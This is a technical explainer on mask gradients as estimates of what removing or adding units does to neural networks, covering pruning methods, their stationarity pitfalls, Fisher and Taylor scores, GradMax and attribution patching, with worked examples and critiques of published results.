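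With interactions this strong, switching a neuron on or off has no single effect. Whether adding a neuron on the left helps depends on which neurons are already present on the right, and the mean mask gradients average over all those cases.

### How far the results carry

The experiment covers one trained network with 20 neurons in one hidden layer. The convexity argument applies to any network of that form, but the sizes of the gradients, and especially the sign of the mean on-gradient, may be specific to this network. A reader of the post suspected that the correlation between a mask and its reverse appears only because the network has a single hidden layer. Hobson replied that he still had to test larger networks.

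The results also depend on the baseline. Switching off one of the four neurons that ignore their input removes a constant push towards "inside", which shifts the predictions everywhere. In a later post on pruning, Hobson adds a removed neuron's average output to the next layer's bias, which is equivalent to using that average as the baseline. Removing a neuron with a constant output then changes nothing and its mask gradient is zero, so these four neurons would contribute almost nothing to the tables above.

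The printed code also uses a larger circle than Hobson intended. He intended a radius of √(2/π), about 0.80, which covers exactly half of the square. The code compares the squared distance from the centre with √(2/π), so the radius is about 0.89 and roughly 63% of the points fall inside. The printed code would not run, because the output layer refers to a variable that is never defined, so the version he ran may also have used a different circle. The larger circle would not affect the convexity argument or the comparison of predicted with measured changes, which both use the same network and test points.

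Random ablation works on much larger networks, though the available evidence concerns a different measure. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) studied three image classifiers with 2,306, 22,720 and 82,944 components. They zeroed random sets of 5% or 10% of the components, between 50,000 and 200,000 times per network, and fitted one additive effect per component for each test image. The fitted effects predicted the results of new random ablations better than estimates from ablating one component at a time, and better than a gradient estimate taken with all components on.

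Shah and colleagues describe the additive form as plainly misspecified for such networks, yet it predicted well. This is consistent with the strong interactions in Hobson's network, because zeroing a twentieth of the components disturbs a network far less than switching off half of them. Shah and colleagues also measured the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, which lacks the curvature that cross-entropy adds.

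## Why does the average gradient nearly vanish after training, and what does its spread say?

Hobson measured his mask gradients in networks with random neurons missing, a condition his training never included. In the complete network, training adjusts the weights until small changes to them no longer lower the loss. Turning a unit down slightly has the same effect as a small change to its weights, so after thorough training the average gradient at a mask value of 1 is close to zero for every unit, even essential ones.

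### Scaling a unit is scaling its outgoing weights

Suppose a unit outputs a, the baseline is zero, and the weight v_j carries the output to unit j of the next layer. With the mask at m, unit j receives v_j·(m·a), which equals (m·v_j)·a. Masking the unit is thus the same as multiplying all its outgoing weights by m, and the chain rule gives

g(1) = Σ v_j · ∂L/∂v_j

At a stationary point of the training loss, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, so this sum is zero too. The same holds for an attention head, whose outgoing weights are its part of the layer's output matrix.

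For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 on every input and alone determines a two-class classifier's logit for class A. Three of the four training examples belong to A. After training, the unit's outgoing weight is log 3, about 1.10, which gives A a probability of 75%. When the mask is 1, the loss gradient with respect to it is −0.27 on each A example and +0.82 on the other example, so the average is exactly zero. But switching the unit off lowers the probability of A to 50% and raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.69.

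The incoming weights lead to the same result. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that, at any step of training, the sum of weight times gradient over a ReLU-type neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, equals the same sum over its outgoing weights. The gradient at 1 therefore vanishes as soon as either set of weights has converged.

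Training often adds an L2 penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, to keep weights small. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, the two slopes balance, so ∂L/∂v_j = −λ·v_j, where L is still the loss without the penalty. Substituting this into the sum gives

g(1) = −λ · Σ v_j²

Every unit with nonzero outgoing weights now looks helpful, but the gradient depends only on the size of those weights. Ranking units by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by weight size, which requires no backward pass. With λ = 0.0001 and squared weights that sum to 1, the gradient is −0.0001 whether removing the unit raises the loss by 0.01 or by 10.

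When the output layer is linear, the earlier convexity bound implies that the switching effect of a unit in the last hidden layer cannot exceed its gradient at 1. No such unit can therefore be harmful on the training data at a stationary point. With the penalty, removing the unit raises the training loss by at least λ times its squared outgoing weights, and the true increase may be thousands of times larger.

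### An average baseline

Replacing a unit with its average output μ instead of zero does not avoid the problem if the next layer has a bias. The input to unit j, including its bias c_j, is then

v_j·(μ + m·(a − μ)) + c_j = (m·v_j)·a + c_j + (1 − m)·v_j·μ

Lowering the mask shrinks the weight and moves the bias by a constant. Training has adjusted both, so

g(1) = Σ v_j · ∂L/∂v_j − μ · Σ v_j · ∂L/∂c_j

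and both sums are zero at a stationary point. If the penalty covers the weights but not the biases, the second sum remains zero and the result is again −λ·Σ v_j².

Without a bias, the second sum need not vanish, because no trained parameter could add a constant to the next layer's input. The argument also doesn't apply to a baseline averaged separately for each token position, since one bias can't add a different constant at each position, or to a baseline from a second prompt, which changes with every example.

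### Where the gradient need not vanish

The argument concerns one particular average, that of the training loss over the training data with every unit on. Changing any of these can bring back a nonzero gradient:

- A narrow task covers only part of the training data. If a unit's gradient averages −1 on 1% of the text, an average of just +0.01 on the rest cancels it. Prompts from that 1% will show the full −1.
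- Another output measure, such as the difference between two logits, has its own slope, and training did not bring that slope to zero.
- On new data, a positive gradient at 1 can show that a unit has overfitted, because turning it down slightly would lower the loss there.
- With other units off, the remaining weights are no longer at an optimum. Hobson's positive average for working neurons in half-empty networks does not contradict the argument.

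Dropout switches off random units during training. At a stationary point of the dropout loss, the gradient with respect to a unit's mask, taken at 1, averages zero over the random sets of other active units, but it may be nonzero in the complete network.

Training may also stop well before a stationary point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the gradient over the full training set. It fell when training BERT and an image classifier on the small CIFAR-10 image collection, but hardly fell for GPT-2. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it rose while the loss kept improving. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presents evidence that the weights may still be moving a long way through flat regions when the loss appears to have converged. Away from a stationary point, there is no longer a reason to expect mask gradients to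 be zero, although a large overall gradient does not make every mask gradient large, since each takes only the component along one unit's weights.

Combining weight decay with normalisation can rule out a stationary point. If multiplying a group of weights by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, as it can for weights that feed a normalisation step, the loss has no slope in that direction and cannot cancel the slope of the weight decay penalty. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that no stationary point then exists unless those weights are zero.

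Some pruning methods keep the first-order term for such reasons. *FGGP* (2024) uses gradients because it removes weights while the network is still training. *Beyond Size* (Das, 2023) builds a pruning score for pretrained language models from gradients on a few samples. *LLM-Pruner* (2023) found first-order scores slightly worse than second-order ones but still competitive, so the gradients it used could not all have been zero.

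### McCann's comparison with measured ablations

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared gradient estimates with measured ablations in trained transformers. Five were small two-layer models that read strings of brackets and reported each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the string was still valid. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output, measured the change in loss, and correlated these changes with the estimates from the gradient at 1.

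The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, +0.11 and +0.59. He describes the estimate as anti-correlated with the truth, but ten components per model are too few to support that. With ten points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the most negative one is borderline. The five average −0.07, with a standard error of about 0.2, which is evidence against a strong positive relation but not for a negative one. The models are also not fully independent, because four of them used the trained input and output weights of the fifth. In that fifth model, the damage from removing a head ranged from practically 0 to 23, so a single head can dominate the correlation.

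McCann repeated the comparison on Pythia-70m, a public language model with six blocks, using eight sequences of 128 tokens. The correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. With six points, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.8 to +0.8. The error in size is more informative, because estimates that small would be useless even if they ranked the blocks correctly.

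On the same blocks, integrated gradients reached a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. McCann moved one component at a time and averaged the gradient over 32 points on each path. That average must come close to the measured effect, so the comparison only tests numerical accuracy. He makes the same point about the small models, where the correlation was above 0.9995.

He attributes the failure of the gradient at 1 to convergence, because near a minimum the gradient is small and mostly noise. The stationarity argument does not fully cover his small models. They have no biases and he used average baselines, so the second sum can be nonzero. He also trained them with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate s_j of its typical size but does not divide the weight decay. Where the gradient and decay terms balance, g(1) is −λ·Σ s_j·v_j² rather than the −λ·Σ v_j²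 that an ordinary penalty would give.

The small models' average gradients may also be near zero because the models are extremely confident. The first of them had an average loss of only about 0.00017. Suppose a unit raises the correct class's logit from −1 to 9 on an example. At a mask value of 1, the gradient on that example is only −0.0012, even before averaging, and half the curvature is 0.006. Together they predict that removing the unit raises the loss by 0.007, but the true rise is 1.31. Pythia-70m's predictions are far less confident for most tokens, so its gradients are more likely to be large on individual examples and cancel in the average. In that case their spread is still informative, whereas the very confident model's spread is also nearly zero.

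### Spread over examples, backgrounds and units

A standard deviation of mask gradients means different things depending on what varies:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What a large spread indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The example | The unit and the background | The unit helps on some inputs and harms on others, or its strength varies |
| The background | The unit and the set of examples | The unit interacts with other units |
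| The unit | The background and the set of examples | Some units have much steeper slopes than others |

With the earlier loss −m₁·m₂, the gradient varies only across backgrounds, so it has a spread even if there is only one example. For the unit that outputs 1 on every input, the gradient varies only across examples, between +0.82 and −0.27, because there are no other units to form a background.

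Hobson's standard deviations combine variation across backgrounds and units but leave out variation across examples. They therefore can't be used in the curvature formula below, which requires the gradient on each example separately.

The error of the estimates can also vary across units. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error of attribution patching on test prompts. A component's error on a separate calibration set correlated strongly with its error on the test set, so the errors depend largely on the component and are not just noise from the choice of prompts.

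The spread of the gradients across examples affects how precisely we can estimate their mean. In the four-example calculation, the gradients at 1 have a standard deviation of 1.10. With that spread, the standard error of the mean is 0.39 over eight independent examples and 0.035 over 1,000. If the true mean is zero, the sign of a small sample's mean is due to chance.

### From squared gradients to curvature

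The mean square of a set of numbers is the square of their mean plus their variance. Once training has brought the mean gradient to zero, the mean squared gradient therefore equals the variance. It also estimates the curvature, which makes it useful for predicting the effect of removing a unit.

Let Q be the probability the network gives to the actual answer, as a function of the mask. The loss is L = −log Q, and differentiating it twice gives

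L′ = −Q′/Q

L″ = (L′)² − Q″/Q

If the answers occur with exactly the probabilities the network gives them, averaging Q″/Q over the answers multiplies each term by its own Q and leaves the sum of the Q″. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their second derivatives sum to zero. The average curvature therefore equals the average squared gradient, which is called the Fisher information. Applying the same step to Q′/Q shows that the average gradient is zero.

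Extending the loss from m = 1 to m = 0 with a constant curvature predicts a change of −g(1) + ½·g′(1). With the average gradient at zero and the Fisher information in place of the curvature, this becomes

L(off) − L(on) ≈ (1/2N) · Σ g_n²

where g_n is the mask gradient on example n and N is the number of examples. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, used this estimate to remove feature maps from networks that predict where people look in an image. They dropped the first-order term because they assumed a local optimum, and report that including it made the pruning worse. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, derive the same score for masks on the heads and neurons of BERT, of which there are about 37,000.

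The formula is appealing because an ordinary backward pass already computes everything it needs, whereas the exact curvature that Zhang and Wang compute takes a further pass for each component. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, compared their first-order score with Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that uses second derivatives. Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute in their implementation, though they say a better implementation might take only 50% longer than the first-order score.

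Applied to the four examples, the formula looks remarkably good:

| Estimate of the change in loss on removal | Value |
|---|---|
| First-order term only | −0.28 |
| First-order term plus half the true curvature | +0.30 |
| Half the mean squared gradient | +0.65 |
| Actual change | +0.59 |

The close match is a coincidence, because the errors in the estimate nearly cancel. Dropping the first-order term adds 0.28, and the squared gradients exceed the true curvature, which adds another 0.07. Ignoring everything beyond the second order subtracts 0.30. For another unit, the errors could all have the same sign.

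Each assumption behind the formula can fail. The most demanding is that, for each input, each answer is correct with the probability the network gives it. Suppose the unit had raised the correct logit from −1 to 2 on all four examples. The network would then give the correct class a probability of 88% each time and be right every time. Half the mean squared gradient would be 0.06, half the true curvature would be 0.47, and removing the unit would raise the loss by 1.19. If the network were wrong in 12% of such cases, those mistakes would account for 88% of the mean squared gradient, so a sample without mistakes would miss most of it.

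Theis and colleagues give a second derivation that replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network's predictions. This divergence has zero gradient at 1 however well the network is trained, and its curvature there is the Fisher information under the network's own predictions. But their final step replaces answers drawn from the network with the actual labels, which reintroduces the assumption. Keeping the drawn answers avoids this and gives the correct half-curvature of 0.47 in the example, though the estimate then measures change in the output rather than harm.

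The formula also assumes that curvature stays constant as the mask goes from 1 to 0, an assumption that failed badly in the example with a logit of 9. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) compared first-order and second-order estimates with brute-force removal in networks of up to two layers. The second-order estimate used exact curvature and consistently did better than the first-order one, but neither ranked the neurons reliably.

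The formula also requires the gradient of a text's total loss, summed over its tokens. Squaring the gradient of the average loss over 128 tokens instead makes the estimated change in that average 128 times too small. This doesn't affect a ranking if all texts have the same length, but it means the score can't be read as a change in loss.

### Signed mean, mean absolute value and mean square

The three ways of averaging can rank the same units very differently. In the table, the first unit is the one from the four examples. Of the other two, one raises the correct logit from −1 to 2 on all four examples, and the other lowers it from 2 to −1 on all four.

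| Unit | Signed mean of g(1) | Mean absolute value | Half the mean square | Actual change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on three, harms on one | +0.28 | 0.82 | 0.65 | +0.59 |
| Helps on all four | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.06 | +1.19 |
| Harms on all four | +2.19 | 2.19 | 2.41 | −1.19 |

Here only the signed mean ranks the units correctly, giving the most useful one the lowest gradient. The absolute value and the square reverse the order completely because the harmful unit has the steepest slopes. A converged network is unlikely to contain such a unit on its training data, since training would have reduced its effect. But such a unit may exist on another task, and an unsigned score would favor keeping it.

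At a stationary point the signed mean is zero for every unit, so it can't be used to rank them, but the mean absolute value and the mean square still can. Molchanov and colleagues made this argument in 2016, noting that the product of activation and gradient averages zero after training but keeps its variance. If the products follow a bell curve around zero, their mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation, so the mean absolute value and the mean square rank units identically.

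Ranking units by mean absolute gradient and by mean squared gradient gives different results when some units have rare but large gradients. A unit with gradients of size 1 on every example has a mean absolute value of 1 and a mean square of 1. A unit with gradients of size 10 on one example in twenty and zero on the rest has a mean absolute value of 0.5 and a mean square of 5. Squaring therefore helps protect the second unit from pruning. That unit may specialize in rare inputs, but a few mislabelled examples could produce the same numbers. Only the mean square is directly linked to curvature. In *PIP* (2025), a pruning method for language models, combining gradients through their squares gave better results overall than summing their absolute values or taking the largest one.

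Taking the absolute value also changes what the score measures. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish the signed change in loss, which favours removing units whose absence improves the network, from the absolute change, which counts an improvement as damage. They found that pruning by the absolute change gave better accuracy. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (2023) replaces the gradient at the network's output with random numbers, so it needs no labels, and pruning worked about as well. A random gradient contains no information about right and wrong answers, so the score can only measure how strongly the output responds to the unit. The similar results suggest that much of the success of unsigned scores comes from measuring this response.

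The order of operations matters as much as the choice of average. In the four examples, averaging the absolute values gives 0.82, but the absolute value of the average is 0.28. Theis and colleagues sum the contributions from all positions in each image, square that sum, and then average over images. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) instead average over a batch of images before squaring, with 256 images per batch on ImageNet.

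For random batches of B examples, the expected square of the batch average is the squared mean plus the variance divided by B. With the gradients of the four examples, the squared mean makes up 6% of the score if each gradient is squared separately, but 94% if gradients are first averaged over batches of 256. The score then depends mostly on the mean, which squaring was supposed to avoid. Molchanov and colleagues reported a related failure in 2019, when they squared the summed contribution of a whole group of weights, which equals the squared mask gradient. For large groups, this score correlated very poorly with the measured importance, which they attribute to average gradients tending to zero at convergence.

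## How well have mask gradients chosen which units to remove or add?

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky used mask gradients to choose which units to remove. They ranked units by relevance, the error without a unit minus the error with it, and estimated relevance as the negative of the mask gradient at a mask value of 1. These gradients fade as training succeeds, which was already a difficulty then.

A simpler method is to judge a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. Mozer and Smolensky objected that the effects of large weights can cancel, that the receiving units may be near saturation, and that a bias could replace a unit whose output hardly varies. Later papers repeatedly compared mask gradients with weight size.

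### Skeletonization

Skeletonization trains the network until every output is close to its target, removes the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, retrains, and repeats. The relevance estimate was tested on small tasks with known answers.

In the cue task, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct output, so the network needed only the first. The trained weights, 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, mostly reflected these correlations. The first input's true relevance was 5.36, but the gradient estimated it at 0.46, less than a tenth of that. The other three inputs were close to zero on both measures, so the gradient still identified the one input the network needed.

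In the rule-plus-exception task, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 input patterns and another handled a single exception, so the rule unit should have ranked higher. With the quadratic error (the sum of squared errors), the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which reverses that order. With the linear error (the sum of absolute errors), the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

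The quadratic error fails because its slope is proportional to the size of the miss. The network learns the exception last, so that pattern still has the largest miss and dominates the estimate. Suppose the output unit is a tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, and it misses its target by 0.02 on each of the 15 ordinary patterns and by 0.1 on the exception. If each hidden unit's mask changes the tanh's input at a rate of 1 on the patterns that unit handles, the quadratic error gives relevances of 0.024 for the rule unit and 0.038 for the exception unit. The linear error gives 0.59 and 0.19.

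Even the linear error's slope shrinks here, because the tanh flattens as its output approaches the target. This may be why the estimate in the cue task was far too small. Mozer and Smolensky trained the weights with the quadratic error and measured relevance with the linear error in a separate backward pass.

They also found that the gradient fluctuated strongly over time, and they got better results by replacing it with a running average that combined 80% of the previous average with 20% of the newest gradient. If the fluctuations at successive steps were independent, the average's standard deviation would be a third of a single gradient's.

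In the train task, a network must distinguish eastbound from westbound trains by seven features. Either of two pairs of features is sufficient, so a random choice among the 21 possible pairs would succeed 9.5% of the time. Skeletonization trimmed the seven inputs to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

Trimming also helped small networks learn. In a task where two control inputs select which of four other inputs to copy, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs. Networks trimmed from eight hidden units to four never failed. On random pairs of inputs and outputs, trimming from six units to two reduced the failure rate from 17% to 8.3%, although on one of the ten training sets it rose from 38% to 55%. Neither experiment included networks with units removed at random, so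 the improvement may come from starting with spare units rather than from the choice of which to remove.

In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (1991), Segee and Carter applied skeletonization to networks that reproduce a sine curve. They trained each network for 30,000 passes and removed the least relevant unit after every 500. One network that would otherwise have had 180 weights ended with 62. Estimated relevance correlated well with true relevance, but the size of a unit's weights predicted true relevance just as reliably and required no extra backward pass. Units with low relevance and large weights were possible in principle but did not seem to occur in practice.

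The cue task contains this kind of case, since its second input had almost no relevance but a weight more than a third as large as the first's. But Mozer and Smolensky built that task from overlapping inputs, whereas the sine networks had only one input. Segee and Carter also zeroed individual weights, and error generally rose most for units whose estimated relevance was large in absolute value. Skeletonization uses the sign of the relevance and removes strongly negative units first, so it could remove a unit that matters.

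### Taylor scores and real removals

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues applied the same straight-line estimate to image networks. In this setting it is called the Taylor score, because it is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. They computed its absolute value on each example and averaged the results. To test the score, they removed each feature map of a trained network in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss. This required 4,224 removals for VGG-16, an image classifier.

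The table uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare this ranking with those of two predictors. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. AlexNet is an older and smaller image classifier. The bird and flower networks were trained first on the large ImageNet collection and then on the new images.

| Network and data | Taylor score, normalised by layer | Weight size |
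|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Normalising means dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer. Without it, the correlation for VGG-16 on birds was only 0.14. One likely reason is that Molchanov and colleagues divided each map's score by the number of positions in the map, a step the mask gradient does not include. In VGG-16, the first maps have 256 times as many positions as the last.

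Weight size gave the better ranking only on ImageNet, the data on which the network first learned its weights. After further training on birds or flowers, the weights may still reflect ImageNet more than the new task. This explanation would also fit the sine networks, which learned their only task from scratch.

The better ranking did not lead to much better pruning. On ImageNet, with 100 training updates between removals, the Taylor score produced more accurate pruned networks than weight size did, but it beat random removal by only 0 to 4 percentage points for the same amount of computation. Both the Taylor score and random removal gave better results with 1,000 updates between removals.

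In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues replaced the score with the squared mask gradient and tested it on newer networks. To measure the true effect of removing each filter (the set of weights that produces one feature map), they set the filters to zero one at a time and ran the network on a few thousand ImageNet images. The next table adds Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line.

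| Network | Mask gradient, Spearman | Mask gradient, Pearson | Weight size, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.967 | 0.300 |

These are correlations across all layers without any normalisation of the scores. The 2016 score reached a rank correlation of only 0.287 on ResNet-101.

All three networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling a filter's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged. This makes the size of those weights partly arbitrary, which may explain why weight size predicted so poorly here.

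Batch normalisation can also spoil the mask gradient. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, placing the masks after a batch normalisation step gave a rank correlation of 0.955 for the layer in front of it. Placing them before that step gave 0.275. The arithmetic explains the drop. If a channel has average μ and standard deviation σ, multiplying it by a positive mask m gives

(m·a − m·μ) / (m·σ) = (a − μ) / σ

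The mask cancels, so the gradient at m = 1 is essentially zero no matter how much the channel matters. (A small constant in the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact.) But at m = 0, the channel loses all its variation. The loss is therefore nearly flat along most of the path and changes abruptly close to 0.

### Ranking and size

For VGG11, the mask gradient ranks the filters almost perfectly, but the Pearson correlation is lower because the gaps between the scores are not proportional to the gaps between the true effects. For the other two networks, the Pearson correlations are above 0.92, and Molchanov and colleagues concluded from them that one can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron. But Pearson correlation stays the same when every estimate is multiplied by the same positive number. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the rank and Pearson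 correlations would both be 1, yet every predicted change would be wrong by a factor of ten.

A ranking is enough to remove a fixed number of units, but deciding when to stop also requires the size of the effects. Mozer and Smolensky fixed the number of removals in advance, though they suggested that a large jump in the lowest remaining relevance might signal that removing more units would do serious damage.

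A high correlation over all units is also weak evidence that the ranking is accurate for the least important units, which are the only ones a pruning method removes. In a ranking of a thousand units, swapping the 10 least important with the 10 just above them barely changes Spearman's correlation, but it changes all of the first 10 removals.

The ranking also goes out of date as units are removed. In their 2019 experiments on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues removed 100 filters at a time and recomputed the scores between rounds. This cut the computation in ResNet-101 by 40% while raising its error rate only from 22.63% to 22.65%. When they pruned the same network more heavily, removing 10,000 filters in one step gave an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 24.62% for gradual removal.

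An accurate estimate of immediate damage may not predict much about the network's accuracy after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) examined whether the scores of the pruned parameters predicted final test accuracy. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.046 for the Taylor score and −0.006 for weight size. Neither differs detectably from zero (p = 0.39 and 0.91), though the paper treats the negative sign of the second as support for weight size, because removing smaller weights should preserve accuracy.

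### Attention heads

Michel and colleagues applied the score to language models in 2019. They averaged the absolute mask gradient over examples, normalised it within each layer, and removed attention heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. They could remove 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

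Removing heads in the order given by the gradient worked better than removing them in the order given by single-head ablations, even though the gradient is supposed to approximate ablation. The ablation order was based on changes in translation quality or accuracy, which occur only when the model's answers change. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed the translation score significantly when removed, and half of those removals improved it. The order of the remaining heads was therefore largely noise. The gradient was computed from the loss, which reflects small changes on every example.

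The score also became more useful during training. In the first two epochs of training a smaller translation model, removing heads lowered performance in proportion to the share removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, up to 40% of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85% to 90% of its original performance.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) later applied the same score at a much larger scale, to a language model with 66 billion parameters. It computed the loss only on the answer that follows the prompt and averaged the scores over several datasets. In 2026, *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* recomputed the score over the full training set in every epoch.

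### Scoring connections before training

In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) masked single connections instead of units and computed the mask gradient before training. For a connection with weight w, the mask gradient at 1 is w·∂L/∂w. SNIP scores each connection by the absolute value of this gradient, keeps the highest-scoring connections and trains only those. In their experiments, one batch of 100 to 128 images was enough to compute the scores. They report that very sparse networks reached nearly the same accuracy as the full ones on three image datasets.

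Computing the scores before training avoids the near-zero averages of a converged network, but it changes the purpose of the scores. An untrained network performs poorly with or without any given connection, so the immediate effect of removing one hardly matters. Lee and colleagues argue that a connection with a steep gradient can influence the loss and should be kept so that training can adjust its weight. They therefore keep such connections even when these increase the loss at present, whereas ranking by Mozer and Smolensky's signed estimate would remove them.

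If the starting weights are too large, units saturate and their gradients become uninformative, so Lee and colleagues recommend initial weights that keep the strength of the signal constant from layer to layer. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later applied SNIP's score to a trained image network to extract the parts that compute a given feature, partly because the score had worked without retraining between removals.

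### Adding connections and neurons

Pruning and growing both use the gradient at the part's current mask value, which is 1 for pruning and 0 for growing. The gradient is more reliable for growing, because pruning moves the mask from 1 to 0 at once, while a growing method can start the new part at zero strength and let training increase it gradually. The gradient at 0 then describes exactly the first step.

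A missing connection has no weight yet, so w·∂L/∂w cannot rank the candidates. They can be ranked instead by the size of ∂L/∂w at w = 0, because a training step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η·(∂L/∂w)². For example, a connection with a weight of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5 has a SNIP score of 0.05, which ranks it below a connection with a weight of 1 and a slope of 0.1, whose score is 0.10. If both connections were missing and started from zero with the same slopes, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.025 through the first and only 0.001 through the second.

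Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, presented RigL, a training method that uses the gradients of missing connections. It starts from a random sparse network and keeps the number of connections fixed. At regular intervals, according to the slides *Rigging The Lottery* (2020), it drops the connections with the smallest weights and uses gradient information only to choose new ones. Weight size requires no extra computation for existing connections, but it cannot distinguish between missing ones. Evci and colleagues report that RigL needed less computation than earlier methods to reach a given accuracy, in tests that included ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a recurrent network on text.

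Adding a whole neuron requires a choice of both its incoming and its outgoing weights. Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, set the incoming weights to zero, so the new neuron outputs zero and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Its mask gradient is also zero, since that gradient contains the neuron's output as a factor. GradMax therefore looks at the gradient of the incoming weights, which is

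(outgoing weights) · G

where G is a matrix averaged over examples. Each entry multiplies the loss derivative at one unit of the next layer by the output of one unit in the preceding layer. GradMax chooses the outgoing weights of a given total size that make this product as long as possible, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition.

For example, let G have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Outgoing weights of (1, 0) produce a gradient of length 3, and weights of (0, 1) produce one of length 1. The squared length is 9 for (1, 0), the best choice, and averages 5 for random weights of the same size. The first training step should therefore gain 1.8 times as much with the best weights as with random ones, on average.

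A new ReLU neuron starts with an input of exactly 0, where the slope is usually set to 0. That would make the whole gradient vanish, so Evci and colleagues set the slope to 1.

The GradMax experiments started with a quarter of the channels and grew the network during training. They compared GradMax with adding random neurons and with a simplified version of Firefly, which chooses neurons that reduce the loss immediately. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

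| Data and network | Small network | Random | Firefly | GradMax | Full network from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-1 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-1 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V1 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 70.8 |

GradMax has the highest accuracy among the growing methods in every row, but only the ImageNet gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Firefly did slightly worse than random growth on ImageNet, so choosing neurons for their immediate effect on the loss did not help there.

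Evci and colleagues also tried setting the outgoing weights to zero instead, which is closer to taking the mask gradient at 0. The neuron now has an output a, and the gradient with respect to its outgoing weights is the average of a·δ, where δ is the list of loss derivatives at the next layer. If a neuron has outgoing weights v and a mask of 0, its mask gradient is the dot product of v and that average. The steepest mask gradient among all v of length 1 therefore has the same size as the gradient that this version of GradMax maximises.

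On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-1, this version reached 92.4% accuracy, and random neurons that also had outgoing weights of zero reached 92.1%. The original GradMax reached only 91.1%, so the choice of which weights to set to zero mattered more than the gradient criterion. With batch normalisation, every growing method reached between 92.8% and 93.0%, whichever weights started at zero.

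## How close is the gradient estimate to the true effect in language models?

Pruning mostly requires a ranking of units, but explaining a language model's behaviour also requires the size of each unit's effect. Attribution patching estimates these sizes from a single gradient. The estimates are nearly exact for very small units, but they miss most of the effect for some of the most important attention heads.

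### Gradients on two prompts

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test case. The clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store ...", should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the answer becomes "John". A unit is on when it outputs its value from the clean run and off when it outputs its value from the corrupted run. The gradient on the clean run is therefore the mask gradient at 1 with every other unit on, and the gradient on the corrupted run is the mask gradient at 0 with every other unit off.

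Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the version that uses the corrupted run:

estimated change = (clean value − corrupted value) · (gradient on the corrupted run)

This method estimates how far replacing one corrupted value with its clean value would move the corrupted run towards the clean answer. Kramár and colleagues instead estimate how much replacing one clean value with its corrupted value would damage the clean run. The two estimates can disagree because the other units have corrupted values in the first case and clean values in the second.

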